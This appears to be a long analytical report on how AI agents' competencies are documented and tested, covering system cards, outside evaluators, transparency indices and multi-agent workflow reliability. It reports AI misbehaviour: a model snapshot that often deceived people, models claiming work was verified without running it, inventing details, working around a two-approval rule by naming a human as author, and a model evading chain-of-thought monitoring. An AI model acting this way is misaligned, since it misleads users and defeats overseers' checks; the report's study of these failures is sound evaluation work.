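Three AI judges, all Claude models, rated 30 public agent projects written in Python on the scheme's properties after reading a selection of files from each. Nobody ran the agents, so no project could get more than two stripes. Seventeen projects got one stripe and one got two. The level of the other 12 stayed undecided because the judges hadn't seen the files they needed. They saw a median of 11 files per project, from folders that held a median of more than 130.

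When a new panel judged the same selection of files, 27 of 30 levels stayed the same. When both the panel and the selection changed, only 11 of 22 did, which is no better than chance. Most individual ratings still agreed, but a property that only one panel could rate was often enough to change the level. Agreement between assessors who read the same files therefore doesn't show that those files were the right ones, so a record should list which files the assessor read.

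The levels are provisional. Naik and colleagues changed some rules after seeing results. Under the earlier rules, 26 projects had one stripe and four had two. Lowering the safety threshold by one point would change the levels of 13 of the 30 projects. Nobody has compared the AI judges with human experts or checked whether agents with more stripes cause fewer incidents.

### Outside testers of frontier models

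AgentStripes used public code, so its assessors could have read more files. Outsiders who test a frontier model before release usually see only what the developer lets them see. For METR's August 2025 report on GPT-5, OpenAI let METR read the model's reasoning traces and answered questions about its training. With ordinary customer access, METR could have observed what GPT-5 did but would have had much less evidence about why. Testers of dangerous abilities also need the developer to give them a version of the model without the usual safeguards.

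Limited testing time can also make results less reliable. In its April 2025 report on OpenAI's o3, METR cautioned that it had tested the model in a relatively short time and with only simple harnesses. A hurried tester may also miss abilities that appear only with large token budgets, like those in the UK AI Security Institute's study. So although independence reduces bias, a low score from a brief outside test may be weaker evidence of a limit than a low score from a long test by the developer.

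Outside testers may also have tested a different version from the one on sale. Apollo Research, a safety organisation, tested an early snapshot of Claude Opus 4 and advised against releasing it because it deceived people so often. Anthropic reported this in the model's system card in May 2025 and released a later version, in which it judged the problem largely fixed. Apollo's warning was good evidence about the snapshot, but only tests of the later version could show whether the model had improved.

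An evaluator's funding can create a conflict of interest even when nobody pays for a particular result. The British government funds the AI Security Institute. METR has said it takes no payment from AI companies for its evaluations, although they have given it free access to models and computing credits. A tester in that position still depends on the developer's goodwill for access to the next model. The assurance firms that would verify Level 3 Profiles may depend on their clients for income, and Hsu and colleagues leave the rules on conflicts of interest and assessors' qualifications for later work.

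Developers can also influence what testers publish. METR disclosed that it had evaluated GPT-5 under a non-disclosure agreement and that OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve the report. A reader can't tell from the report alone whether OpenAI removed anything unfavourable. A competency record could address all of these points in a few lines, as in this invented entry: "An outside group tested the 1 May snapshot, with safeguards removed, from 4 to 22 May. The developer supplied free computing credits and could delete confidential details. It deleted two passages about training data but no results."

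### What developers withhold, and what they could show instead

Developers have good reasons to keep some evidence private. A detailed account of how a model helped plan an attack, or a list of requests that get past its safeguards, could help an attacker. Test files may contain customers' data, or instructions and harness code that competitors would copy. Published test questions can leak into training data.

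None of these reasons requires hiding the evidence from everyone. An assessor can work on the developer's premises, so confidential files never leave. A government institute with security clearance can read an account of an attack that would be dangerous to publish. For hidden tests, Hsu and colleagues suggest recording the version of the question set and using a cryptographic commitment. For example, the developer can publish a hash of the questions before the test, which keeps them secret but lets an auditor confirm later that nobody changed them.

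A commitment doesn't show that the questions were hard enough, or rule out that the developer ran ten tests and reported only the best. An outsider has to see the questions and the full list of tests to check this. Hsu and colleagues raise the possibility of a registry that samples submitted Profiles. Such a registry could discourage selective reporting if developers had to register each test before running it.

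The number of trials, the dates, the model version, the tester's name and the uncertainty of the result rarely help an attacker or a competitor, so keeping them secret is harder to justify. The case for publishing scores is less clear, because attackers can learn from a low score for one safeguard where to try first. A developer could withhold that score until it has fixed the weakness, and meanwhile record that the test took place and who has seen the result. Hsu and colleagues say it is an open question which details can stay private while still letting other people verify the findings.

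## What developers publish and whether readers can use it

Developers of leading models already publish more than most buyers will read. The system card Anthropic released in June 2026 for Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 is 319 pages long and would take more than ten hours to read at two minutes a page.

### What fills a 319-page card

| Chapter | Pages | What a buyer can find there |
|---|---|---|
| Front matter | 14 | Summary, corrections, which versions Anthropic tested |
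| Severe risks (weapons, AI research, misalignment) | 42 | Examples of failures in everyday work |
| Cybersecurity | 12 | Skill at finding and exploiting flaws, strength of the safeguards |
| Safeguards | 18 | Responses to harmful and harmless requests |
| Agentic safety | 11 | Resistance to malicious instructions hidden in files or web pages |
| Alignment | 119 | Invented facts, overconfidence, careless investigation |
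| Model welfare | 34 | Little that bears on a purchase |
| Capabilities | 56 | Benchmark scores, from coding to healthcare |
| Appendix | 13 | Supplementary material |

Most of the evidence of useful abilities is in the capabilities chapter, but there is no matching chapter on limitations. A bookkeeper who wants the model to read invoices could find a test of PDF comprehension on page 277 and tests of office and finance work from page 289. Two warnings that matter just as much are on page 21, among the results on chemical weapons. Specialists who tested the model found arithmetic errors that they had to check by hand. The model also presented derived quantities with equal confidence whether it had looked them up, estimated them or invented them, and the specialists could tell which only by recalculating them. These were chemistry tasks, so they don't show how often the same problems occur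 with invoices, but a bookkeeper who skipped the chapter wouldn't know to look for them.

Test conditions appear partly in the introduction and partly beside each test. The scores for other companies' models generally come from those companies or from public leaderboards, so one row of a comparison may mix results from different test harnesses. The alignment chapter ends with 36 pages on uncertainties such as whether the model notices that it is being tested and whether it might underperform on purpose. Those pages help a reader judge the safety results, but they don't help a bank decide whether a finance score would hold for its own work.

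A reader of the card also needs other documents, because Anthropic explains its progress-tracking index in an earlier model's card and analyses the overall risk from all its models in separate Risk Reports. It doesn't publish its internal measurements of how much AI speeds up its research, although it relied partly on them for one of the card's main conclusions.

### Work reported as tested when it was not

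Some of the most useful pages for someone planning to use the model describe how it failed in ordinary work. Anthropic sampled 886 everyday uses of a nearly final version, had Claude search them for clear, fixable problems and for mistakes that a competent employee wouldn't make, and then grouped the results.

| Type of failure | Cases in 886 uses | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Stated an unchecked guess as fact | 41 | Reported a software release as healthy after searching for one type of error, while 77,000 errors of another type built up |
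| Reported work as done or verified when it wasn't | 16 | Called a rebuilt revenue report "verified end-to-end" without running it |
| Worked around a block | 9 | Tried to list a human as the author of its code, so that the change would need one approval instead of two |
| Ignored an instruction or required step | 4 | Built a screenshot tool that could have disrupted the user's video meeting, though its notes named a better tool |
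| Invented details | 3 | Described a security flaw on the strength of a test session in which nothing had happened |

In the revenue case, the model ran several checks but never ran the report, though it was supposed to. The user ran the report immediately, and it failed.

The 16 cases are 1.8% of the 886 uses. The share of verification claims that are false is probably higher, because many of the uses probably ended without such a claim. Claude may also have missed some cases or flagged others wrongly.

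The problem also appears outside the worst sessions. Anthropic describes four other sessions, which it chose as typical because they scored near the median for their category. In one, an engineer asked the model to translate a set of safety tests. The model presented its code as "verified by tonight's run", but it had changed the code after the run, and the engineer had to push it to run the final version.

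Anthropic collected the failures to support its conclusion that the model can't replace its researchers and so hasn't crossed a risk threshold. A developer has less reason to look for a weakness that affects only customers, such as misreading credit notes, because finding it doesn't support any safety claim.

### How OpenAI and Google present the same information

OpenAI published the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) on 3 September, the day it released the model. The card opens with a seven-point safety overview that presents the model's abilities mainly as risks. Astra is the company's first model to reach the "Critical" level for cybersecurity. With the right tools, it can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and develop ways to exploit them without a person guiding each step.

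One of the seven points is that Astra controls its chain of thought, its written reasoning, better than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and sometimes evaded monitoring in tests that instructed it to. This is bad news because OpenAI relies partly on reading a model's chain of thought to catch misbehaviour. Putting this in the overview is useful because a busy reader may read no further.

OpenAI is also fairly explicit about test conditions. It built its main safety tests from cases that earlier models handled badly, and it warns that the error rates don't represent average use. It ran these tests without the safeguards that surround the released product. It reports 95% confidence intervals for its tests of resistance to jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get past a model's refusals. OpenAI also warns against comparing the scores with those in older cards, because its datasets and graders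 change. The comparison columns in the newest card are therefore a better guide to trends than scores taken from several cards.

According to Google DeepMind's *Frontier safety*, Google publishes the full results of its risk evaluations in safety reports and summarises them in model cards. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) has sections on elicitation and outside testing, and one on the key assumptions behind its assessment of loss of control. Publishing these assumptions is useful because readers can later check whether they still hold.

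The model cards are short. In Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.7 Flash* (2026), nine entries, including those on training data, acceptable use and the approach to safety evaluation, refer the reader to the previous version's card. The paragraph on known limitations mentions hallucinations, occasional slowness and knowledge that may stop at January 2025 in some areas, and then also refers to the older card.

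The table of scores is a better guide to the model's limits. Google recommends the model for "enterprise workflows", yet it scored 30.4% on AutomationBench, which the card describes as a test of enterprise workflow automation, and 34.0% on comprehension of expert PDF documents. Both were the best results in the table, so the model may be a sensible choice among its rivals. But customers also need to know how much of this work it gets wrong, and the limitations section includes neither score.

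The scores are published without error margins. On FrontierCode, a test of code quality, Gemini 3.7 Flash got 43.6% and Claude Sonnet 5 got 42.7%. If the test had 300 tasks (an invented number) and each was marked pass or fail, the 95% margin on each score would be more than five points either way, and readers couldn't tell which model was better. Google DeepMind reports its automated safety results only as changes from the previous model. Violations on text requests rose by 1.17 percentage points, which could mean a rise from 1% to about 2% or from 20% to about 21%. Its reviewers found that nearly all the flagged violations were false alarms or not serious, which is reassuring, but readers still need the actual rate.

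A good test of a developer's card is whether an outsider can trace a measured behaviour to a safety claim, then to the measures taken and the risk that remains. This standard comes from *How Frontier AI Labs Present Safety Claims*, an analysis of cards from four developers. Google gives "modest average red-teaming scores" as one reason why Gemini 3.7 Flash stays below a threshold for biological and chemical weapons. The model's card doesn't include those scores, so a reader can't even trace the measured behaviour to the safety claim without opening another report.

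Referring readers to an older model's card is a bigger problem when the new model does a different job. Gemini Robotics ER 2 helps robots understand space and detect whether they have completed a task. For its known limitations, Google DeepMind (2026) only refers readers to the card for Gemini 3.5 Flash, a general-purpose model. A factory operator would want to know how often the robotics model mistakes a failed grip for a successful one, but a general-purpose model's card is unlikely to include that.

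### Late and missing cards

A model card is most useful when people are deciding whether to adopt a model, but developers have sometimes published theirs much later. Google released a preview of Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025 without one. Fortune's *Google Gemini 2.5 Pro missing model card in apparent violation* (2025) notes that Google had pledged at the White House in July 2023 to publish reports on major releases that advanced the state of the art. Those reports were to cover safety evaluations and significant limitations.

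Google DeepMind then published a short card, the *Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview Model Card* (2025), in which it promised one detailed report per model family, after the 2.5 series became generally available. A longer report appeared in late June, and British lawmakers later accused the company of a breach of trust, according to Fortune's *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of breach of trust* (2025). The "preview" label doesn't seem a good reason for the delay, because people were already using the model.

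Publishing one report per model family also leaves gaps. An AI governance expert quoted in Fortune's *Google Gemini 2.5 Pro model card published* warned that Google might stop publishing separate results for versions trained further for coding or cybersecurity, which can behave very differently from the original. Other companies disclosed little too. Meta's card for Llama 4 was about as brief as Google's, and OpenAI published no safety report for GPT-4.1, saying it was "not a frontier model". That explanation may be reasonable for catastrophic risks, but customers need to know a cheaper model's limits as much as the best model's.

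Companies differed widely in what they published about dangerous abilities. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) compared seven developers' disclosures. For biology and chemistry, Anthropic had reported more than ten evaluations of Claude Opus 4, with human and AI results for comparison, while DeepSeek had reported none for R1.

By late 2026, the main gaps seem to be in the documentation of variants rather than flagship models. For example, OpenAI's system card for GPT-5.4 Thinking didn't cover GPT-5.4 Pro. OpenAI now documents some variants as additions to another model's card. Its *Deployment safety* lists GPT-6.1 Terra as an addendum to the card for GPT-6 Astra. This is better than no documentation, but readers have to work out which of Astra's results still apply to Terra.

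Late cards are also hard to spot afterwards. The index in Google DeepMind's *Model cards* lists a single "published or updated" date for each card. For Gemini 2.5 Pro that date is 27 June 2025, and the entry doesn't show that the preview had come out in March.

### Measuring how complete the records are

The best-known measure of disclosure is the Foundation Model Transparency Index, which scores companies on 100 yes-or-no indicators. Wan, Klyman and colleagues (2025) scored 13 companies in *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index*. Seven companies prepared their own reports, and the researchers gathered the information on the other six. The average score was about 40, down from 58 in 2024 and close to the 2023 average of 37. IBM, whose researchers proposed the FactSheet in 2018, scored 95, while xAI and Midjourney each scored 14.

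The fall from 58 to 40 overstates how much companies have cut back. The researchers replaced many of the indicators in 2025 and added companies such as xAI and Alibaba, so the two averages measure different things. Some companies have clearly published less, however. In 2024, for example, AI21 Labs disclosed the computing power and energy it used for training, but it did not do so in 2025.

A low score doesn't necessarily mean that a company's competency record is poor, because the index covers the whole company and 34 of its indicators concern resources such as training data, labour and computing power. The findings on evaluation are more relevant to competency. Wan and colleagues report that companies usually publish test results but often explain their methods too briefly for anyone to repeat the tests. No company adequately disclosed how far its training data overlapped with the test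 questions, so readers can't rule out that a model had seen some of the answers.

In *AI Transparency Atlas*, Mamirov, Azmain and Wang (2025) used a cheaper method, which cost less than $3 in total. Their software searched the web for public documentation on 50 models. Three language models then rated each topic as detailed, merely mentioned or absent, and the majority rating counted. The leading companies scored about 80%, while most others scored below 60%. Documentation of hallucinations was worth four points per model, and the 50 models together lost 124 of the possible 200 points.

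The two studies gave xAI very different scores, 14 out of 100 in the index and about 80% in the Atlas. One reason is that the Atlas gives 45% of its weight to safety evaluations and critical risks, which xAI's card for Grok 4.1 emphasises, and only 15% to training data. The index also covers topics that the Atlas leaves out, such as how people use the models after release. A company's "completeness" score therefore depends heavily on which topics the checklist includes and how it weights them.

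Neither score covers a buyer's main question, which is how well a model performs its intended tasks. The Atlas scoring table has no entry for this, so a developer could earn full marks without publishing a single success rate for coding, translation or reading invoices. The software also measures whether documentation exists, not whether it is accurate. Its validation consisted of running it on varied types of model, which doesn't establish that the three raters were right.

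The Atlas team also examined 100 cards from Hugging Face, a website where developers share models. More than 90% covered architecture, evaluation metrics and computing requirements. About 60% mentioned uses the model was unsuitable for, and many entries on safety, bias and limitations were superficial.

Earlier work on the same website found worse documentation. In *What's documented in AI?* (2024), Liang and colleagues analysed 32,111 model cards and found that developers filled in the training section most often. Evaluation, limitations and environmental impact were among the sections most often left empty. The sample of 100 cards may contain far more well-maintained models than this larger collection, so comparing the two doesn't establish that documentation has improved since.

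In *Model Cards Revisited*, Puhlfürß, Butzke and Maalej (2025) drew 43 ethical requirements from guidelines and documentation frameworks and compared them with ten real model cards. Developers concentrated on capabilities and reliability and neglected fairness, explainability and users' autonomy. Ten cards are too few to estimate how common these gaps are, but they illustrate how a card can describe performance well and still omit something an affected person needs to know.

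### Attempts at a common format

The 100 Hugging Face cards in the Atlas used 947 different section names. Information about use appeared under 97 names, and even licence information appeared under eight. A person can usually guess that "How to use" and "Intended applications" contain similar information, but software that compares thousands of models will often miss one of them.

One remedy is a general standard for documenting datasets and models. NIST has been working on a "zero draft" of one, an early text that standards bodies can then develop. Another remedy is to standardise how developers report each evaluation. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025) proposes rules for reporting tests of chemical and biological risks. Developers would describe how they built and graded the test, how they elicited the model's performance and which human results they compared it with.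 The paper draws on consultation with 23 experts and includes a three-page template.

Mamirov and colleagues want developers to publish 20 to 30 core fields in a data file as well as a document. The fields would include the model's version, intended use, exact benchmark names and known risks. A buyer could then search for every model with a published result on a particular test, and a regulator could see at once which developers had left a field blank.

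Figures entered in the same field aren't necessarily comparable, though. A comparison website would rank the invoice reader higher if its supplier entered 99.4% (of invoice fields) under "accuracy" instead of 97% (of whole invoices). The file would therefore have to state what counted as a success, how many trials were run and where the test cases came from.

A standard form also makes it easy to fill in the boxes without adding information. The Gemini 3.7 Flash card has nearly every heading a reader might want, but many of the sections refer to another document. The column heading in its table of safety changes lists Gemini 3.6 Flash as the comparison model, while a footnote lists Gemini 3 Flash. The footnote is probably left over from an earlier card. More headings wouldn't have prevented that mistake or made the card's paragraph on limitations more specific.

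The wording of a field affects how easily developers can fill it with boilerplate. They can answer "Known limitations" with a sentence about hallucinations that would be true of any language model. A field for "the five kinds of intended task that failed most often, with the number of trials and failures for each" would be much harder to fill that way. Developers should still have room for free text, because no standard form would have had a field for a model that declares its work verified without running it. A short set of precise test data, with an open section for unexpected failures, seems a better compromise than a long form or a 319-page narrative.

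### Whether records change what readers do

All these efforts are based on the assumption that a better record leads to better decisions, but there is very little evidence for it. Liang and colleagues tested one effect by adding detailed cards to 42 popular Hugging Face models that had sparse cards or none, and found a moderate association with higher weekly downloads. People may have found the models easier to understand, or the models may only have looked more professional. The downloads don't show that anyone chose a more suitable model or avoided misusing one.

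In *Interactive Model Cards* (2022), Crisan, Drouhard and colleagues interviewed 30 people, some experts and others analysts without formal training in machine learning, as they used ordinary model cards and versions that let them try the model. The results support designing cards carefully and letting readers test the model on their own examples. The researchers studied how people made sense of the cards, but didn't measure whether the analysts' later decisions improved.

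Research on how people generalise from a model's answers shows why readers need help. In *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024) showed participants whether a model had got one question right, then asked them to judge how likely it was to get another right. Across about 19,000 such judgements on 79 tasks, people generalised in consistent, predictable ways.

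Those habits can mislead people about language models, whose abilities are more uneven than a person's. When mistakes mattered a lot, more capable models such as GPT-4 could do worse than weaker ones on the questions people chose to give them. The stronger model's successes had made people confident about questions it would get wrong, while they were more cautious with the weaker model.

The study used models from 2024 or earlier and exam-like questions, so the size of the effect may differ for today's agents. If the pattern still holds, a capabilities chapter full of gold medals and record scores could make some readers' forecasts worse. A few examples of surprising failures on easy tasks might correct those forecasts better than another benchmark result. Nobody seems to have tested this with a current system card.

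It wouldn't be difficult to test whether a competency record improves people's decisions. Researchers could give 300 bookkeepers the same invoice reader and randomly assign them to receive its full documentation, a one-page record that includes its known failures, or nothing. Each bookkeeper would then decide which of 40 new documents to check by hand. The researchers could compare how many errors got through in each group and how much time went to unnecessary checks.

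## How combining models changes what they can do and how they fail

A wholesaler might use the invoice reader as the first of ten steps, followed by others that match the supplier, check the tax, choose an account, schedule the payment and so on. Suppose each step has its own competency record with a success rate of 99%. If every step has to succeed and failures are independent, the chance that an invoice gets through correctly is

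0.99 × 0.99 × … × 0.99 = 0.99^10, or about 90%

If a workflow has ten steps, each handles 95% of invoices correctly, and errors are independent, the chance that an invoice passes through every step without an error is about 60%. About four invoices in ten then go wrong.

The formula assumes that nothing corrects an error, that each step receives the kind of input its testers used, and that failures at different steps are unrelated. Dropping only the last assumption means that anywhere from 50% to 95% of invoices could get through ten 95% steps. The figure is 95% if all the steps fail on the same invoices, perhaps because of poor scans, and 50% if no two steps fail on the same invoice. The ten records can't narrow this range, because testing one step at a time doesn't reveal which failures coincide. The workflow therefore needs its own claim, with its own derivation and tests.

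### Checks, votes and shared causes

Suppose a checker follows each 95% step, catches 80% of its errors and sends the work back for one more attempt. The step's success rate rises to

0.95 + 0.05 × 0.8 × 0.95 = 98.8%

About 89% of invoices then get through all ten steps, up from 60%. This assumes that the checker never rejects correct work and that the second attempt is as likely to succeed as the first. A model that has misread a credit note once will probably misread it again, so retrying may fix far fewer errors than calculated. The check is still useful if the invoices it rejects go to a person.

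Another approach is to have several agents do the same step and vote. *The Six Sigma Agent* (2026) proposes this redundancy as an alternative to improving each agent. If five agents each succeed 95% of the time and fail independently, a majority vote is right 99.9% of the time, and a workflow of ten such steps succeeds about 98.8% of the time. But if 2% of inputs at each step mislead all five agents at once, while their other errors remain independent, the workflow's success rate falls to about 81%, and adding more voters hardly helps. Engineers call this a common-cause failure. Five copies of one model with the same instructions are especially prone to it.

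When agents discuss their answers, pressure to agree can suppress a correct minority view. *Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes a forecasting case in which this happened as agents criticised one another's answers.

### Handoffs and lost context

Some handoffs fail because the output has the wrong format. *MASLab* (2025) examined AgentVerse, a method in which a language model recruits a team of agents by listing them in a set format. With Qwen-2.5-14B, a fairly small model, format errors caused 53% of the failures on one general-knowledge benchmark and 57% on a mathematics benchmark. These errors are easy to catch because a simple program can reject the output and request another.

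A handoff that is well formed but wrong is harder to catch. In another case from *Coordination as an Architectural Layer*, the later stages of a pipeline didn't check whether the evidence from earlier stages had any substance, and the pipeline produced a confident but unsupported probability. In the wholesaler's workflow, the reader might enter a credit note as a positive total. Because that is a valid number, the payment step would send the supplier money that the supplier owes the wholesaler, even though every step after the first worked as its record describes.

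In *AI Safety Evaluations Need To Consider Cascading Effects*, Neumann and Singh illustrate how a small input can escalate. An employee tells a company's mental health chatbot, "I'm feeling overwhelmed". A database adds the employee's recent messages about deadlines and late nights. A separate service classifies the messages together as a crisis, another model responds to that crisis, and the company ends up with a formal report about a moment of stress. Testing the classifier on single messages wouldn't reveal the problem if the crisis rating depends on what the database adds.

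Information can also disappear between steps. If a manager says not to pay a supplier until a dispute is settled, but the coordinating agent leaves this out of its instructions to the payment agent, the payment agent has no way to take the dispute into account.

The best-known classification of such failures is MAST, from Cemri, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* Six human experts helped to analyse seven popular multi-agent frameworks on more than 200 tasks. The taxonomy has 14 failure modes in three groups:

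- faults in the system's design, such as an agent that disobeys the task specification
- misalignment between agents, such as failing to ask for clarification or ignoring another agent's input
- inadequate checking of the result

The dataset now contains 1,642 traces, or logs of runs. Cemri and colleagues argue that better models alone won't remove all these failures, because even an organisation of capable people can fail if its structure is flawed. The systems date from 2025 or earlier, so the frequencies may no longer hold, but testers can still use the categories as a checklist.

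MAST covers agents that share a coordinator and a workspace. *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* (2026) extends the analysis to agents that act for different people or organisations and hold private information. Two of its failure modes, "wording-driven discovery" and "undiscovered capability", have no counterpart in MAST. They matter for competency records because an agent's well-tested skill doesn't help a workflow if the agent in charge never finds it or chooses another agent whose description sounds better.

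### What Mythos 5 gained from working in teams

On BrowseComp, a set of 1,266 questions whose answers are hard to find on the web, a single Claude Mythos 5 agent scored 88.0%. A lead agent with asynchronous subagents scored 93.3%, which cut the failure rate from 12% to 6.7%. Anthropic tested three harnesses for teams:

| Harness | Who does the work | What the agents know | Who waits |
|---|---|---|---|
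| Orchestrator with blocking subagents | Subagents search; the orchestrator can only delegate | A new subagent starts afresh on each subtask | The orchestrator waits for every subagent to finish |
| Fixed team | Three, five or ten agents with the same tools, one of them the lead | All see the full task and can message one another | Agents work independently and can choose to wait for messages |
| Asynchronous subagents | The lead searches too, and creates long-lived subagents | Subagents see the lead's instructions but not the original task | The lead carries on while subagents work |

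Every multi-agent version scored higher than the best single agent. At any given accuracy, at least one of the two non-blocking harnesses was faster and used fewer tokens than the blocking one. Anthropic explains that a blocking orchestrator must wait for its slowest subagent in every round, and that new subagents probably use tokens to recover context that long-lived ones already have.

The 93.3% score therefore applies to Mythos 5 in one particular arrangement, and a buyer who runs a single agent should expect closer to 88%. The ten-agent team scored 92.2%, which is clearly better than one agent, but with 1,266 questions, the 1.1-point gap between the two team scores is too small to show which arrangement is better.

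Overall, the fixed team was 2.2 times as fast as a single agent when it had three members, and 2.7 times as fast when it had five or ten. On easier questions, which earlier Claude models had answered correctly at least half the time, the ten-agent team's median speed was 0.8 times that of a single agent, but its total time was half as long.

An invented example shows how both can be true. A single agent takes 4, 4 and 40 minutes on three questions, and a team takes 5, 5 and 14. The team is slower on two of the three, but its total is 24 minutes instead of 48. A firm that mostly asks quick questions could find the team slower nearly every time. Anthropic calculated its times from token counts at fixed processing rates, plus the time the tools took, so actual waits may be longer or shorter.

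The gains in speed and accuracy came with higher token use. The same was true on ProgramBench, where agents rebuild a program from its compiled version and documentation. A five-agent team finished 7.9 percentage points above a single agent and reached a 60% pass rate 3.2 times as fast. Each team member had the same token limit as the single agent, so the team could use up to five times as many tokens. Some of the gain may come from the extra tokens rather than the division of labour.

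### When a team does worse than one agent

*Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) compared a single agent with four kinds of team. All had the same tools, prompts and amount of computation, so a larger budget could not explain differences in their results. In the simplest kind of team, agents worked separately and the system joined their outputs. The others used a coordinator, a debate between agents, or both. The study tested 260 combinations across nine models and six benchmarks.

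| Benchmark | Single agent's success rate | Best team, relative change | Worst team, relative change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | 34.9% | +81% | +57% |
| Web research | 31.8% | +9% | −35% |
| Office tasks | 62.9% | +6% | −11% |
| Command-line work | 34.4% | +2% | −19% |
| Software engineering | 52.2% | −2% | −15% |
| Crafting in Minecraft | 56.8% | −39% | −70% |

Averaged over all of these, teams did 0.3% worse than single agents. The average doesn't help predict any one case, because the results depend on whether the task divides naturally. In financial analysis, one agent could study regulatory news while another read company filings and a third assessed the effect on operations. To craft a wall in Minecraft, a single agent looked up the recipe, moved the materials and made the wall. A team gave the recipe to one agent, the inventory to another and the crafting to a third,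 although only the third agent's work was necessary, and messages between them used up much of the budget.

Kim and colleagues found that teams usually stopped helping once a single agent succeeded on more than about 45% of tasks. The office tasks are a small exception, and Mythos 5 is a much bigger one, since it scored 88% alone and still gained from teamwork. Budgets probably explain part of the difference, because Kim and colleagues allowed an average of about 4,800 reasoning tokens per attempt, while Anthropic's agents could use a million or more. Mythos 5 is also far more capable than the newest models in the study, which include GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. Because the 45% threshold was found with small, equal budgets, it shouldn't go into a competency record as a general rule.

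In the study, teams whose agents worked separately had an "error amplification" of 17.2, compared with 4.4 for teams with a coordinator. This measure estimates the extra computing work that coordination failures cause, not the increase in wrong answers. Across all the benchmarks, teams of separate agents failed on 63.0% of tasks and a single agent failed on 53.4%, so the teams failed about 1.2 times as often.

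Coordination reduced some errors and introduced others. Agents with a coordinator overlooked established facts at a rate of 8.3%, compared with 16% to 25% for single agents, so dividing up the work doesn't have to mean losing context. But when agents could also message one another directly, failures such as misread messages and conflicting assignments rose to 12.4%, from 1.8% with a coordinator alone.

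The figures for software engineering and command-line work are less certain because each combination was tested on only 20 tasks, which typically gives a margin of error of about 20 points either way. Kim and colleagues' formula picked the best arrangement for 87% of the combinations held back from fitting, but it predicted success rates on unfamiliar kinds of task much less accurately. A developer can use it to choose which arrangement to test first, but not to supply the success rate for a record.

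No single team size is best either. In *When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems* (2026), token use per agent on app development tasks was lowest with about eight agents, and coordination overhead raised it in larger teams. Total token use kept rising as teams grew. In Kim and colleagues' tests of web research, an older Gemini model did best with seven agents, while a stronger one did best with fewer when its agents debated.

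### When consistent parts contradict each other

*Locally Coherent, Globally Incoherent* (Kotawala, 2026) proves a theorem about workflows that combine probabilities. Suppose one agent estimates a 60% chance that the Republican will win an election, and another, asked only about the Democrat, also answers 60%. Each estimate is possible by itself, but they add up to 120%, even though at most one candidate can win. If the system bought bets at these prices, someone could sell it two 60-cent bets, one on each candidate, that each pay $1 if that candidate wins. The system would spend $1.20 and get back at most $1.

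The theorem applies when exactly one component answers each question and the system collects the answers. Consistent components then guarantee a consistent whole if and only if no constraint links one component's questions to another's. The chance of rain in Lima and the chance that a Canadian bill passes have no such link, so any two probabilities are consistent. The two election questions are linked because both candidates can't win. A link makes a contradiction possible but not certain, since answers of 60% and 40% would be consistent.

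Kotawala measures a contradiction by its distance from the nearest consistent set of answers. If one of the two candidates must win, the nearest consistent answers to (0.6, 0.6) are (0.5, 0.5), and the distance is

√(0.1² + 0.1²) = 0.14

In one test, four specialist agents each estimated the chance that the largest US AI flotation of 2026 would come from a particular sector. None was told that the four sectors covered every possibility. Their estimates added up to 250%, a distance of 0.75 from the nearest consistent set. A program can move such estimates to that set, but only if someone specifies how the questions are linked. The corrected estimates may still be inaccurate, just as a 50–50 forecast for a one-sided election is consistent but inaccurate.

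When Kotawala randomly assigned linked questions to four mid-range models, their answers contradicted each other in 94% of the sets in which exactly one outcome had to happen. With stronger models, including Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5, the contradictions were 39% smaller on average but no rarer, appearing in 97.8% of these sets.

Most of these tests simulated the assignment of questions, and real workflows can do better. When a leading reasoning model acted as planner and could consult the specialists before submitting the answers itself, none of 200 trials produced a contradiction, but it needed nearly seven calls per question instead of one. The risk is greatest when no part of the workflow looks at all the answers together. For example, if one model reads an invoice's net amount and tax while another reads the total, both can return plausible numbers that don't add up, an error that a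 simple sum would expose.

### Combined actions that no single agent may take

Permissions can combine in unintended ways too. Suppose one of the wholesaler's agents can update suppliers' bank details but not make payments, and another can pay approved invoices but not change bank details. A fraudster poses as a supplier and emails the first agent a new account number. The second agent then pays a genuine invoice into the fraudster's account. Together, the agents can send money to an account that an outsider chose, which neither can do alone.

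In the Agent Reliability Profile's terms, both agents have stayed within their permitted actions. Testers who try to provoke each one into a prohibited action would find nothing wrong. Firms divide such duties between employees partly so that the second person may notice something odd, but a payment agent that treats the supplier database as correct doesn't provide that protection. A workflow's record therefore needs limits on sequences of actions, such as this invented one: "No payment goes to an account changed in the past 14 days unless a person has phoned the supplier."

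Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026) warn in *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, a report for the Australian government, that groups of agents may acquire capabilities that no single agent has and that nobody responsible for the agents approved.

Who can prevent this depends on who controls the agents. If the wholesaler runs both, it can compare their permissions and block the dangerous sequence. If another company runs the agent that maintains the bank details, the wholesaler may not know what that agent is allowed to change. Reid and colleagues point out that organisations in this position depend on shared rules, and that agents on the open internet may have no common authority to set those rules. The wholesaler can still refuse to pay into a recently changed account until someone has confirmed it.

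## How to derive and test a claim about a whole workflow

A wholesaler that wants a success rate for its invoice workflow can run the whole workflow and count the failures, or calculate the rate from tests of the separate agents. When one agent changes, calculation requires new tests only for that agent, but it depends on assumptions about how failures combine. *More Agents, More Reliable?* (Tunctürk, Papadopoulos and colleagues, 2026) proposes a method that makes these assumptions explicit and tries it on a system small enough to check directly.

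### Calculating a failure rate from tests of each agent

The method builds on HIP-LLM, from *A Hierarchical Imprecise Probability Approach to Reliability Assessment of Large Language Models* (Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Guo and colleagues, 2025). HIP-LLM measures a single model's reliability as the chance that it completes a given number of future tasks without a failure, for a stated operational profile. The tester starts from a prior, an assumption about the failure rate before testing, and updates it with the test results. Because experts can reasonably disagree about the prior, HIP-LLM uses a range of priors and reports the resulting range of reliability estimates, or "envelope".

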